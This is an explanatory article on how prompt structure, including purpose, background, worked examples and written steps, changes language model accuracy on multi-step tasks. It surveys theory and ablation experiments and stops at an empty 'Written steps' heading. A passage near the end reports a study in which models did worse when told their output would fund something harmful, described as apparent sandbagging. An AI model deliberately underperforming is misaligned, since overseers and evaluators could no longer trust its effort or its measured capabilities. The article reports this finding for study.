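# How Prompt Structure Changes a Language Model's Performance on Multi-Step Tasks

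## What prompt structure is and the three meanings of "step by step"

A large language model is a program that continues text. A prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including standing instructions from a chatbot's maker that the user may never see. Prompt structure means which parts the prompt contains (the purpose of the task, background facts, worked examples, ordered steps), the order they come in, and whether they arrive together or over several messages.

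The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. Training has already fixed the model's parameters, the numbers behind its predictions, and nothing in a prompt alters them, as *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) explains. A prompt works only by changing the text that the model continues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, described the same mechanism: an instruction or a few demonstrations specify the task, and the model carries it out "simply by predicting what comes next". Developers now also train models on instructions paired with answers so that the models follow plain requests better.

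A multi-step task can go wrong at any step, and because the model continues from its own earlier output, an early mistake can carry into later steps. Small error rates compound even when errors are independent. A model that handles each of 40 items correctly 99% of the time would get all 40 right about 67% of the time (0.99^40), and at 95% per item, about 13% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and a model may correct some of its own. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined 50 wrong answers that Google's model LaMDA gave to school maths problems. In 46% of them, the reasoning was correct apart from a small mistake such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The rest contained major errors of meaning or coherence.

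### A treasurer's request, bare and complete

Suppose the treasurer of a small sports club has 40 receipts and a three-month bank statement. She pastes both into a chatbot and writes: "Match these receipts to the bank statement and report any discrepancies."

A human bookkeeper would ask whether a payment that reached the bank two days after the receipt counts as a discrepancy, whether one transfer covering three receipts counts as three discrepancies or none, and whether the report should list the matches too. Brown and colleagues similarly noted that a request for a table of 200-metre world records leaves open what the table should include and how to lay it out. A chatbot that doesn't ask such questions will still settle them, and the treasurer may not notice how. She can settle them herself by adding four parts to her prompt.

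| Part | What the treasurer adds | What this supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The club's auditor will use your list to decide which payments to query." | Who will read the result, and what it has to be good for |
| Background | "Card payments reach the bank up to three days after the receipt date. We pay the sports hall once a month, in one transfer that covers several receipts." | Facts about this club that the model has no other way to obtain |
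| Worked example | "From last quarter. Receipt: Baker's Sports, 3 March, £24.50. Statement: 5 March, BAKERS SPT, £42.50. Correct entry: Baker's Sports, amounts differ by £18.00, possible swapped digits." | The form of an entry, the level of detail, and a case where an abbreviated name still counts as a match |
| Ordered steps | "1. List every receipt with date, payee and amount. 2. Find the statement line for each. 3. For receipts left over, look for one payment equal to the sum of several. 4. List statement lines with no receipt. 5. Check that all 40 receipts appear exactly once." | What to do, in what order, and how to tell that the work is complete |

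Her prompt is now complete, with everything in one message. Her bare request was zero-shot, meaning it contained no worked examples. A prompt with some examples is few-shot, although Brown and colleagues used a separate term, one-shot, for a prompt with exactly one.

AI companies recommend all four parts, at least some of the time. Anthropic's *Be clear and direct*, an older guide to the company's Claude models, lists useful background to give, such as what the result is for, its audience and the workflow it belongs to. An example in Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* shows most clearly why stating a purpose helps. A rule against ellipses covers only ellipses. If the prompt adds that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them, the model also has a reason to avoid other symbols the engine cannot pronounce. Mentioning the auditor might help the treasurer's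 prompt in the same way. None of her five steps covers a bill the club paid twice, but an auditor would want to know about it. Anthropic also counts examples among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, but the treasurer's single example does not show how to record a receipt that has no payment.

Other people divide the prompt differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, OpenAI's guide for ordinary users has four optional parts: goal, context, output format and boundaries. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers and company posts and identifies 21 properties, among them clear objectives, demonstrations, logical structure and the division of a hard task into manageable steps. Because there is no agreed way to divide a prompt, two experiments that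 both report the effect of "adding context" may have added quite different things, so it helps to look at the actual prompts.

### Three things people call "step by step"

The phrase causes more confusion than any of these labels, because it covers three separate practices.

One meaning is asking the model to reason before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues did this with worked examples. An ordinary example gave only the answer to a sum, such as 11, but theirs first showed the working: five tennis balls, plus two cans of three, makes 11. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both methods raised the scores of large models of the time on maths word problems. The sentence contains no information about any particular task, so Kojima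 and colleagues could use it for arithmetic, coin flips and date puzzles alike. In the treasurer's prompt, it would add nothing about late card payments and would change only how much working the model writes before it lists the discrepancies.

Writing out the procedure, unlike adding "Let's think step by step," gives the model information about the task. The treasurer's five steps are a procedure, and Plaat and colleagues give a shorter one for a problem about marbles: work out how many Mary had, then how many her friend had, then the total. That information can be wrong. If the treasurer had told the chatbot to accept a match only when the dates agree exactly, a model that followed this instruction would have reported nearly every card payment as a discrepancy.

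"Step by step" can also mean handing over the task in pieces, which covers two arrangements. In turn-by-turn delivery, the treasurer sends her bare request, reads the answer, explains about card payments, reads the new answer, and only then remembers to mention the sports hall. The chatbot's earlier attempts stay in the conversation as part of the text it continues. Many people work this way without planning to. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) describes the need for several clarifying exchanges as a typical result of a poorly structured prompt. In a pipeline, someone divides the work in advance over several model calls. One call turns the receipts into a table, another matches the table to the statement, and a third writes the report. Each call receives only what the software passes on. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a simple two-phase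 pipeline. The model first wrote a plan without access to tools, and then a fresh prompt gave that plan to the same model to carry out with tools.

Experiments often mix these practices. Kojima and colleagues called the model twice for each question, first to generate the reasoning and then, with that reasoning included in the prompt, to extract a final answer, so their famous sentence was part of a small pipeline. Starace's plan is also a written procedure, but the model wrote it. Readers need to know which of these practices the researchers varied to interpret such a result.

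Much of the apparent disagreement about prompting comes from skipping that check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome and letting the model choose its route, and warns that older prompts often over-specify the process. This advice is about written procedures, whereas Kojima and colleagues tested a request to reason, so it doesn't reverse the 2022 findings, though it can look like it does. Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, do so without being asked; OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes them as generating an internal chain of thought. That doesn't mean the treasurer can delete her five steps, let alone the fact about the sports hall.

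Some real disagreement may remain even after we separate the three meanings. Anthropic recommends numbered steps when order or completeness matters. OpenAI's user guide, as quoted by The Decoder, advises people to describe a process only "when the process itself matters". These conditions are similar, and the treasurer, who needs all 40 receipts in the report, arguably meets both. But this is advice from companies about their own products, and experiments are needed to show whether a written procedure helps a strong model with a job like hers.

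### A short timeline

- **2020.** Brown and colleagues popularise few-shot prompting with GPT-3. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in a prompt, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. The treasurer's receipts and bank statement might have filled that space on their own.
- **2022.** Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting in January. Kojima and colleagues follow in May with the version that needs no examples.
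- **Late 2024.** In September OpenAI announces o1, the start of the current line of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, taught the model to break hard steps into simpler ones and to correct its mistakes. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" trick.
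- **2025 and 2026.** Written procedures become standing equipment for agents, models that work through a task with files and tools. Coding agents read context files such as AGENTS.md when they start, and open skill files when a task calls for one.

A result from 2022 therefore concerns models that usually answered immediately unless asked to reason. A result from 2026 may concern a model that reasons by default, or the same model with reasoning switched off.

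### Why a low score may reflect the prompt

People who test models use the word "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance on a test through prompts, tools and settings. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques including prompts that encourage a model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research that puts the gains on a par with those from five to twenty times more training compute. It is concerned that testers who try a single careless prompt may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous, when a more patient user could get it to do so.

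METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, turned this into a rule for interpreting failures. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that reveals little about ability. For example, a bug may have cut off the task instructions, or the instructions were ambiguous and the agent chose a reasonable reading that the scorer did not accept. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. METR adds a third class for trade-offs, where a fix for one kind of task causes trouble on others, and calls the whole scheme informed guesswork. If the treasurer's chatbot reports every two-day delay because nobody defined "discrepancy", the failure is spurious, and an evaluator should repair the prompt and rerun the test.

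Her third step is a harder case. Suppose the chatbot never tries adding up several receipts to match one transfer on its own. METR counts it as a real failure when a model fails for lack of a task-specific hint. An evaluator who puts that hint in the prompt will probably see a better score, but has also done part of the job. This doesn't matter to the treasurer, who only wants a correct list, but it makes the task an easier test of what the model can do alone.

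The differences in performance can be large. Starace ran five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading, and varied the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompt, tools and files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with the best and worst of three harnesses differed by 14 percentage points over all runs, and by 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect. The weakest harness also had different tools, so some of that gap may be unrelated to how the prompts divided the work.

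Published scores seldom come with enough detail to settle this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, on medical questions with no examples, reasoning mode or tools, and report that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then shortens this to "AI fails". The researchers' finding may be accurate for the configuration they tested. In the paper's audit of articles from 2022 to early 2026, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The paper does not claim that better elicitation would overturn the results, and nobody can tell whether it would without new runs.

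### Which evidence answers which question

Theory can explain why a missing fact or an extra example should matter to a system that predicts text, and for which tasks, but it gives little idea of how large the effect is. Researchers measure that with controlled experiments. The cleanest is an ablation, in which they add or remove one part of a prompt and keep the rest fixed. An ablation could show whether the treasurer's five steps still help once the prompt includes the background, for one model and one kind of task. To test whether she should give the model the whole job at once, researchers can compare a complete prompt with one delivered turn by turn, or a single call with a pipeline.

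Trials with software agents are closer to real work because they involve long tasks, files and tools. More things vary at once, so these trials are better at showing whether a whole written procedure helps than which sentence in it made the difference. Studies of people show what treasurers and other users type and whether they would write the better prompt without help, which no benchmark measures. Finally, researchers measure prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's score changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. If randomly rewording the treasurer's request moves the score by five points, a five-point gain from her worked example is no evidence that the example helped.

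## Theories of why prompt structure could matter

A prompt can improve an answer by supplying information the model could not otherwise have, by showing which of many possible tasks the user has in mind, or by getting the model to write intermediate results that it can build on. One sentence may do all three, but the mechanisms lead to different predictions about which additions will help and when they will stop helping.

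### Facts the model cannot guess

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, an early analysis of GPT-3, point out that the model's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue a text. An ambiguous prompt has many plausible continuations, and the user wants only some of them. For example, when GPT-3 is given "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence, its most common failure is to continue in French, because nothing in the prompt rules out a longer French passage. Reynolds and McDonell advise writing a prompt that fits only the wanted answer.

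Suppose half of all clubs would call a two-day bank delay a discrepancy and half would not. If the treasurer sends only her request, no model, however capable, can be right about this more than half the time on average, unless it asks her or finds a clue in the documents. Adding a sentence about how her club treats such delays removes that limit.

On this account, adding a missing fact to the prompt should help strong models as well as weak ones, but only if the model doesn't already have that fact. A model can infer a missing fact through more reasoning only if the documents contain clues to it. For example, it might detect that every card payment arrives late, but it can't work out what this particular auditor thinks is worth querying.

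### Examples as evidence about the task

Worked examples can supply facts too, but they may help mainly by identifying the task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. In-context learning is the field's name for picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from the fact that a training document usually keeps to one pattern, which they call its concept. A biography might go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. If it then receives "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads it to "Polish". In symbols:

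p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt.

Suppose only two concepts fit the treasurer's request. Strict reports mention late payments, and lenient reports omit short delays. Before seeing any examples, the model gives the lenient concept a probability of 25%. An entry that omits a two-day delay has a probability of 80% in a lenient report and 20% in a strict one, since even strict bookkeepers sometimes leave dates out. Each such example multiplies the odds of "lenient" by four, from 1:3 to 4:3, then 16:3, then 64:3.

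| Examples that ignore a delay | Probability of the lenient concept | Probability that the next entry ignores a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 54% |
| 2 | 84% | 71% |
| 3 | 96% | 77% |

The last column comes from the formula. After one example, the value is 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.2, or about 0.54. It cannot exceed 80%, because even lenient reports are only that consistent. So the early examples should help most, and an example that fits both concepts equally should not help at all. The treasurer's example separates the two concepts because the Baker's Sports payment reached the bank two days late and the correct entry mentions only the amounts. An explicit sentence about card payments could shift the odds as much as several examples would.

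A prompt made of examples differs from ordinary documents because it changes subject abruptly. A biography, for instance, wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the concept the examples share if each example adds more evidence for that concept than the jumps add error. Its predictions then become as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple processes in which an unseen state changes from token to token and determines how likely each token is. It also assumes that the language model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept appeared in training. In small models trained on artificial text with five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. In-context learning failed when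 the prompts used concepts absent from training.

Reynolds and McDonell had already argued from GPT-3's behaviour that examples often help the model locate a task it has already learned rather than teach it the task. They tested this on French-to-English translation, which ten translated sentences are too few to teach, and scored the results with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On the larger of two GPT-3 versions, OpenAI's ten-example prompt scored 27.9 in their rerun, while a prompt with no examples, only the labels "French:" and "English:", scored 33.3. Adding one example to the labels-only prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example as part of a continuing story. On the smaller version, however, the ten-example prompt scored 25.1 and the labels-only prompt 23.5. These results show that examples are sometimes dispensable, but one task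 and two models can't establish that examples never teach. Experiments with wrong labels in the examples test that claim more directly. Reynolds and McDonell also accept that examples may be the best way to convey an unusual format, which is much of the reason the treasurer needs hers.

If examples mainly identify a task, much of their text should be redundant. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) repeatedly deleted pieces of a few-shot prompt, keeping each deletion only if the model's output still matched the original on two test inputs. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they removed 65.3% of the characters on average. The output depended on the labels and logical expressions that set the pattern, but not on most of the prose. This fits the idea that examples mainly identify the task, though the experiment covered only one specialised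 task, turning programming requests into logical formulas.

The Bayesian formula is probably only an approximation of what real models do. If examples are interchangeable, a strict Bayesian reaches the same conclusion in any order, but in Xie and colleagues' experiments with artificial text, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models also violate the martingale property, which requires that a forecaster's prediction not drift on average as it takes in data drawn from its own forecasts. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that later theorists have loosened the original assumptions, so the broad account doesn't depend on hidden Markov models.

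### Written steps as extra computation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. It can process many tokens in parallel, but when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps it can complete in one pass. A model that must answer immediately has only that one pass. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from that result in the next pass.

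Researchers make this precise with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems that logic circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the input, and theorists widely believe, without proof, that it is larger than TC⁰. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assumed that NC¹ is larger and studied evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations. They proved that a transformer of fixed depth that answers immediately must fail on some inputs once the problems are long enough, even if its width grows polynomially with their length. They also constructed transformers of constant size, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, that solve these problems by writing out the working.

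In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how the number of reasoning steps it writes grows with the input length, n. A number of steps proportional to log n, perhaps ten for a 1,000-token input, adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem on which it would help. With a number of steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols in order and updates a small fixed memory. With a number of steps polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A brief sketch of the reasoning may therefore be too short to help with a long serial task.

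In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assumed that the network rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. One pass can then compute only functions in AC⁰, a still smaller class whose circuits can't compute whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With T written steps, the transformer can simulate any logic circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate at each step.

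All these models are idealised. Feng and colleagues, like Merrill and Sabharwal, let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also require a simplified form of attention and a slight change to the standard normalisation of each layer's input. Li and colleagues allow a different network for every input length. Still, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, supports the main division. It reports that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, while those with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

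Written steps might also help simply because they contain more information. Li and colleagues ran an experiment to separate this effect from that of the extra computation. They trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. One group learned to write the arrangement after each step. Another group received the same intermediate arrangements as training targets but could not write them down and read them back before answering. The second group was right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing among five numbers, while the models that wrote their steps did well.

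On this account, writing intermediate steps should help most with serial problems and much less with tasks that are largely lookups, such as matching one receipt to one bank payment. The treasurer's five numbered steps are part of the input, so they add no computation unless the model writes out the results as it follows them. A reasoning model already writes intermediate results, so asking it to "think step by step" may change little. The extra computation doesn't have to take the form of readable text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that gain serial steps by running the same layers repeatedly.

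### When splitting a choice reduces error

A model may be able to answer in one pass and still do better in stages. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a question as a choice among possible answers and derive a power law for the error:

error ∝ m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

Here m is the number of options, D is the number of training examples, and d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. Adding options hurts performance because each option then has fewer training examples and lies closer to its neighbours.

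Now suppose the model reaches one of N answers through n smaller choices with m options each, so that N = m^n. Each choice is easier, but the errors add up. The total is at most proportional to n · m^(2/d), against N^(2/d) for a direct answer. With 1,000 answers and d = 6, the formulas give:

| Route to one of 1,000 answers | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1,000 | 10.0 |
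| Two steps | about 32 | 6.3 |
| Three steps | 10 | 6.5 |
| Ten steps | about 2 | 12.6 |

In this case, reasoning in two or three steps produces less error than answering directly, but reasoning in ten steps produces more. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), about 20 here, and the best depth is (2/d) · ln N, about 2.3 steps. If each step already has fewer than e^(d/2) options, adding steps increases the error. Nadgir and colleagues also predict that the best length falls as models become more capable.

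Nadgir and colleagues tested the prediction by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 maths problems with five different prompts. The shortest asked only for important steps, and the longest asked the model to check everything twice. Error was generally lowest at intermediate lengths, but they say that the tests do not prove an optimal length exists. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the hardest contest problems showed no clear optimum and they chose the difficulty groups for those problems to give the clearest signal. The theory also assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the model can already recognise plausible next steps, so it may not cover tasks such as creative writing.

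Errors can compound over a long chain of reasoning, as they can over the treasurer's 40 receipts. Ten independent steps at 95% each all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so a direct answer that is right 70% of the time would be the better choice. The power-law model also lets errors accumulate, but it makes smaller choices more reliable, whereas this calculation keeps each step at 95% however small it is. To match the direct answer, each of the ten steps would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time. If the model caught and repaired half of its mistakes along the way, the success rate per step would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and the whole chain would succeed about 78% of the time. A pipeline can also lose information between calls, which neither calculation includes.

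### Whether trained models use the extra capacity

An impossibility theorem applies to every network that meets its assumptions, however it was trained. The positive theorems show only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their results do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million problems per dataset. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions reached almost perfect accuracy on all four tasks, while models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%. But these models were trained on the same tasks they were tested on. A user of a general chatbot relies on the prompt to bring out a suitable procedure, and Feng and colleagues don't explain how a prompt does that.

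*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that chain-of-thought prompting mostly constrains a model to imitate patterns of reasoning from its training data. This is closer to the identification account, in which "Let's think step by step" points to a familiar kind of text. Imitation and computation are compatible explanations, since an imitated calculation can still produce intermediate results that later steps use. However, a gain that comes mainly from computation should depend on how serial a problem is, whereas one that comes mainly from imitation should shrink as problems depart from the training data, even if those problems are no more serial.

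None of these theories predicts how large an effect an actual prompt will have. The impossibility theorems apply to inputs that are long enough, but we can't tell from them whether 40 receipts is long enough for a particular chatbot. The probabilities in the Bayesian example are invented, and Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that the quantities in their formula are hard to estimate for real tasks.

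## Experiments that add or remove purpose, background and written steps

In an ablation, researchers either add one part to a bare request or remove that part from a complete prompt. They run both versions on the same items with the same model and calculate the difference in score. Adding a part and removing it can give different results because parts of a prompt often overlap, so the effect of one part can depend on which others are present.

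The treasurer's prompt has such an overlap. She mentions in the background that one transfer to the sports hall covers several receipts, and in the third step she tells the chatbot to look for one payment equal to the sum of several receipts. Adding either sentence to her bare request might be enough for the chatbot to match the sports-hall receipts, so removing only one from the complete prompt might change nothing. A researcher who only tested removing one sentence at a time could conclude that both are useless, but deleting both would bring the original error back.

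Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) measured an overlap of this kind in *Much Ado about Prompting*. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to classify messages from a voting game by the depth of the writer's strategic reasoning. The prompt contained either a one-line instruction or the full text of a codebook (the manual researchers write for human coders), each with or without the codebook's worked examples.

| Instructions in the prompt | Correct without examples | Correct with examples | Gain from examples |
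|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 47.4% | 84.8% | 37.4 points |
| Full codebook text | 81.3% | 84.0% | 2.6 points |

The examples are worth 37 points or 3, depending on what else the prompt contains. The same goes for the codebook text, which adds 33.9 points without the examples and takes off 0.8 with them. The overlap itself has a simple measure, the interaction:

interaction = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

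Here the interaction is 84.0 − 84.8 − 81.3 + 47.4, or −34.7 points. A negative interaction means that the two parts' benefits overlap. When the interaction is positive, each part helps more if the other is present, so removing one from the full prompt lowers the score by more than adding it to a bare prompt raises it.

A factorial experiment avoids the problem by testing every combination of parts, but the number of prompts grows quickly. Four parts that are each present or absent require 16 prompts. Çelebi and Penczynski, who also tried shortened versions of some parts, needed 32 for each strategic-reasoning task before they added any examples. Most researchers instead add or remove one part at a time.

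### Background and definitions

Çelebi and Penczynski took their three codebooks from experimental economics. One defines what counts as a promise in chat messages between players who can contribute to a common pot. The other two define levels of strategic reasoning. Roughly, a level-0 player ignores what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. The models classified 1,494 statements for promises, 493 messages from the voting game and 851 from a set of coordination games. A classification counted as correct if it matched a label that two human coders had agreed on.

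The experiment ran in March and April 2026 and used about 703,000 requests. It tested GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open models from Alibaba, the 397-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. Each prompt combined category definitions, a description of the economic experiment and, for the strategic tasks, the underlying theory. The table compares two prompts without worked examples, one containing only one-line definitions and the other containing the full text of all these parts.

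| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2% → 74.2% | 47.4% → 81.3% | 49.6% → 81.0% |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9% → 64.3% | 52.5% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 68.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5% → 66.2% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 43.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% → 63.3% | 53.1% → 70.8% | 38.8% → 64.4% |

The full text hardly helped with promises, and the larger Qwen model scored four points lower with it. On the strategic tasks, it raised every model's score by at least 15 points. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute the difference to models having already learned what a promise is, whereas levels of strategic reasoning are a technical idea that seldom appears in training text. The missing-fact account predicts this pattern. With the bare prompt, the model also had to classify a player's level as 0, 1, 2 or 3 without any definition of the numbers, a task a human coder would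 have done badly too.

Each part of the prompt partly made up for the lack of others. When the definitions were a single line, adding the theory helped a good deal. Adding only the description of the experiment helped slightly or hurt performance, but it was useful alongside the theory, presumably because a model needs an explanation of the levels before details of the game can help it recognise them. With full definitions, neither addition made much difference to the two larger models. The two smaller models did best with full definitions and little or no further background.

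High reasoning effort did not make up for the text missing from the one-line prompt. With that prompt, it lowered GPT 5.4's score on the voting game by 11.5 points and raised its score on the coordination games by 19.7. The full text raised the score by more than 30 points on both, and high reasoning effort then added no measurable improvement.

With the full prompt, including worked examples, GPT 5.4 agreed with the human labels 82 to 88% of the time, depending on the task. Çelebi and Penczynski report this range for all four models, but their results for the other three run from 68% to 87%. Every model's score is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers dropped messages the coders disagreed on, and those are likely to be the hard ones. They acknowledge that their material is a best case, with carefully written codebooks and players who discuss a narrow subject under fixed rules.

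Background helps far less when the prompt already contains the definitions. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. The minimal prompt listed the candidate definitions. A richer prompt added the surrounding sentences, synonyms for each sense, dictionary codes and a system message, and also changed the answer format. With reasoning effort held fixed, the richer prompt scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than the minimal one across ten models.

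To find out which additions mattered, Philippov and colleagues added them one at a time to the prompts for two of Google's open Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Adding the surrounding sentences raised the models' scores by 0.91 and 0.78 points, and adding the synonyms raised them by 0.72 and 0.54. Adding both raised them by 1.54 and 1.18, slightly less than the sums of the separate gains (1.63 and 1.32), so the effects may overlap slightly. Adding dictionary codes to the minimal prompt raised the larger model's score by 0.31 points, but removing them from the rich prompt did not lower it. That also looks like overlap, but 0.31 points is only about 15 of the 4,861 test items, and I would not rely on a difference that small.

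Small gains per item matter in a long task. The richer prompt raised the per-item accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 94.2% to 95.2%. If errors were independent, the model would get all the items in a 40-item task right about 14% of the time with the richer prompt, up from 9% without it.

In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) found that many parts of a prompt make one kind of error more common and another less common, whereas the two experiments above treat a part as something that either helps or doesn't. Anglin's team wrote several versions of each part of a prompt for spotting gratitude, positive meaning making (finding some benefit in a bad experience) and negative core beliefs (sweeping negative judgements about oneself or others). For each concept, they assembled 50 random combinations and compared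 the average F1 scores of prompts with and without each part. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

No single prompt component changed GPT-5.4's average F1 by more than 0.03, and omitting the description of the texts' source changed it by at most 0.02. But whole prompts differed more. On new texts, the prompt that had scored best for negative core beliefs reached 0.83, while the one that had scored worst reached 0.55.

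The rules in those two prompts suggest how small average effects can produce such a gap. Both prompts included rules against counting statements about "some people" and conditional statements. On average, these rules lowered recall by 0.13 and 0.12 respectively, and raised precision by nearly as much. The worst prompt added another restrictive rule and a narrow definition, while the best balanced the restrictions with two rules that favour a "yes", such as counting distrust of people in general. Averaging a rule's effect over random combinations of the other components hides this interaction, because a strict rule may help in a lenient prompt and hurt in one that is already strict. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, since the fresh texts included only 65 true cases of negative core beliefs.

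### Purpose, reasons and appeals to effort

The treasurer's line about the auditor states what the output is for. People easily confuse this with giving the reason for a particular rule, as in Anthropic's example of the text-to-speech engine that cannot pronounce ellipses, or with stressing that the work is important. Stating the use can help the model decide what to include, and giving a reason can help it extend a rule to new cases, but stressing importance adds no information about the task.

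Appeals to effort can still improve performance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and Chinese-to-English translations. Every prompt described a competition whose winning entry would fund healthcare at a children's hospital. One version ended by stressing that the competition was important and that the model needed to perform well. Three other language models then compared the outputs from the two versions without knowing which prompt had produced which.

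The judges preferred the exhorted version in 76.8% of the pairs they didn't call a tie, averaged over the 28 combinations of model and task. The preference was statistically clear in 25 of the 28. It was strongest for essays, at 84.0%, and weakest for translation, at 61.8%. These win rates don't measure how much better the exhorted version was, since it could win most comparisons by a small margin.

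Naming a valuable consequence had no such effect. Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and ranked the outcomes by its choices. They then promised the model that a winning entry would bring about an outcome from either the top or bottom third of its ranking. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the untied comparisons, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations showed a clear benefit. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task.

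When the prompt said that success would fund something harmful, the output won only 40.5% of comparisons against output from a prompt that named no consequence, even after the researchers excluded refusals. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one could.

The children's hospital and the promised outcomes were rewards for good work. They gave the model no clue to what a reader of the essay would need, so these experiments don't test the treasurer's sentence about the auditor. Testing that sentence would require counting how many bills paid twice appear in the report with and without that sentence in the prompt.

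The evidence on whether giving reasons for rules helps is indirect. Çelebi and Penczynski expanded their codebooks by 50 to 275% with explanation, rationale and detailed criteria, and GPT 5.4's accuracy did not change significantly. But the codebooks were already detailed, and the expansion mixed reasons with other material. Anglin and colleagues gave a reason for one of their rules: benefits of therapy do not count as meaning making, because therapy is not a negative event. Prompts with this rule had an average F1 0.02 higher than prompts without it, but no prompt gave the rule without the reason, so the reason may have contributed nothing. A direct test would compare the rule with and without its reason on cases that the rule's wording does not cover, where reasons should help according to Anthropic's advice.

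### Written steps

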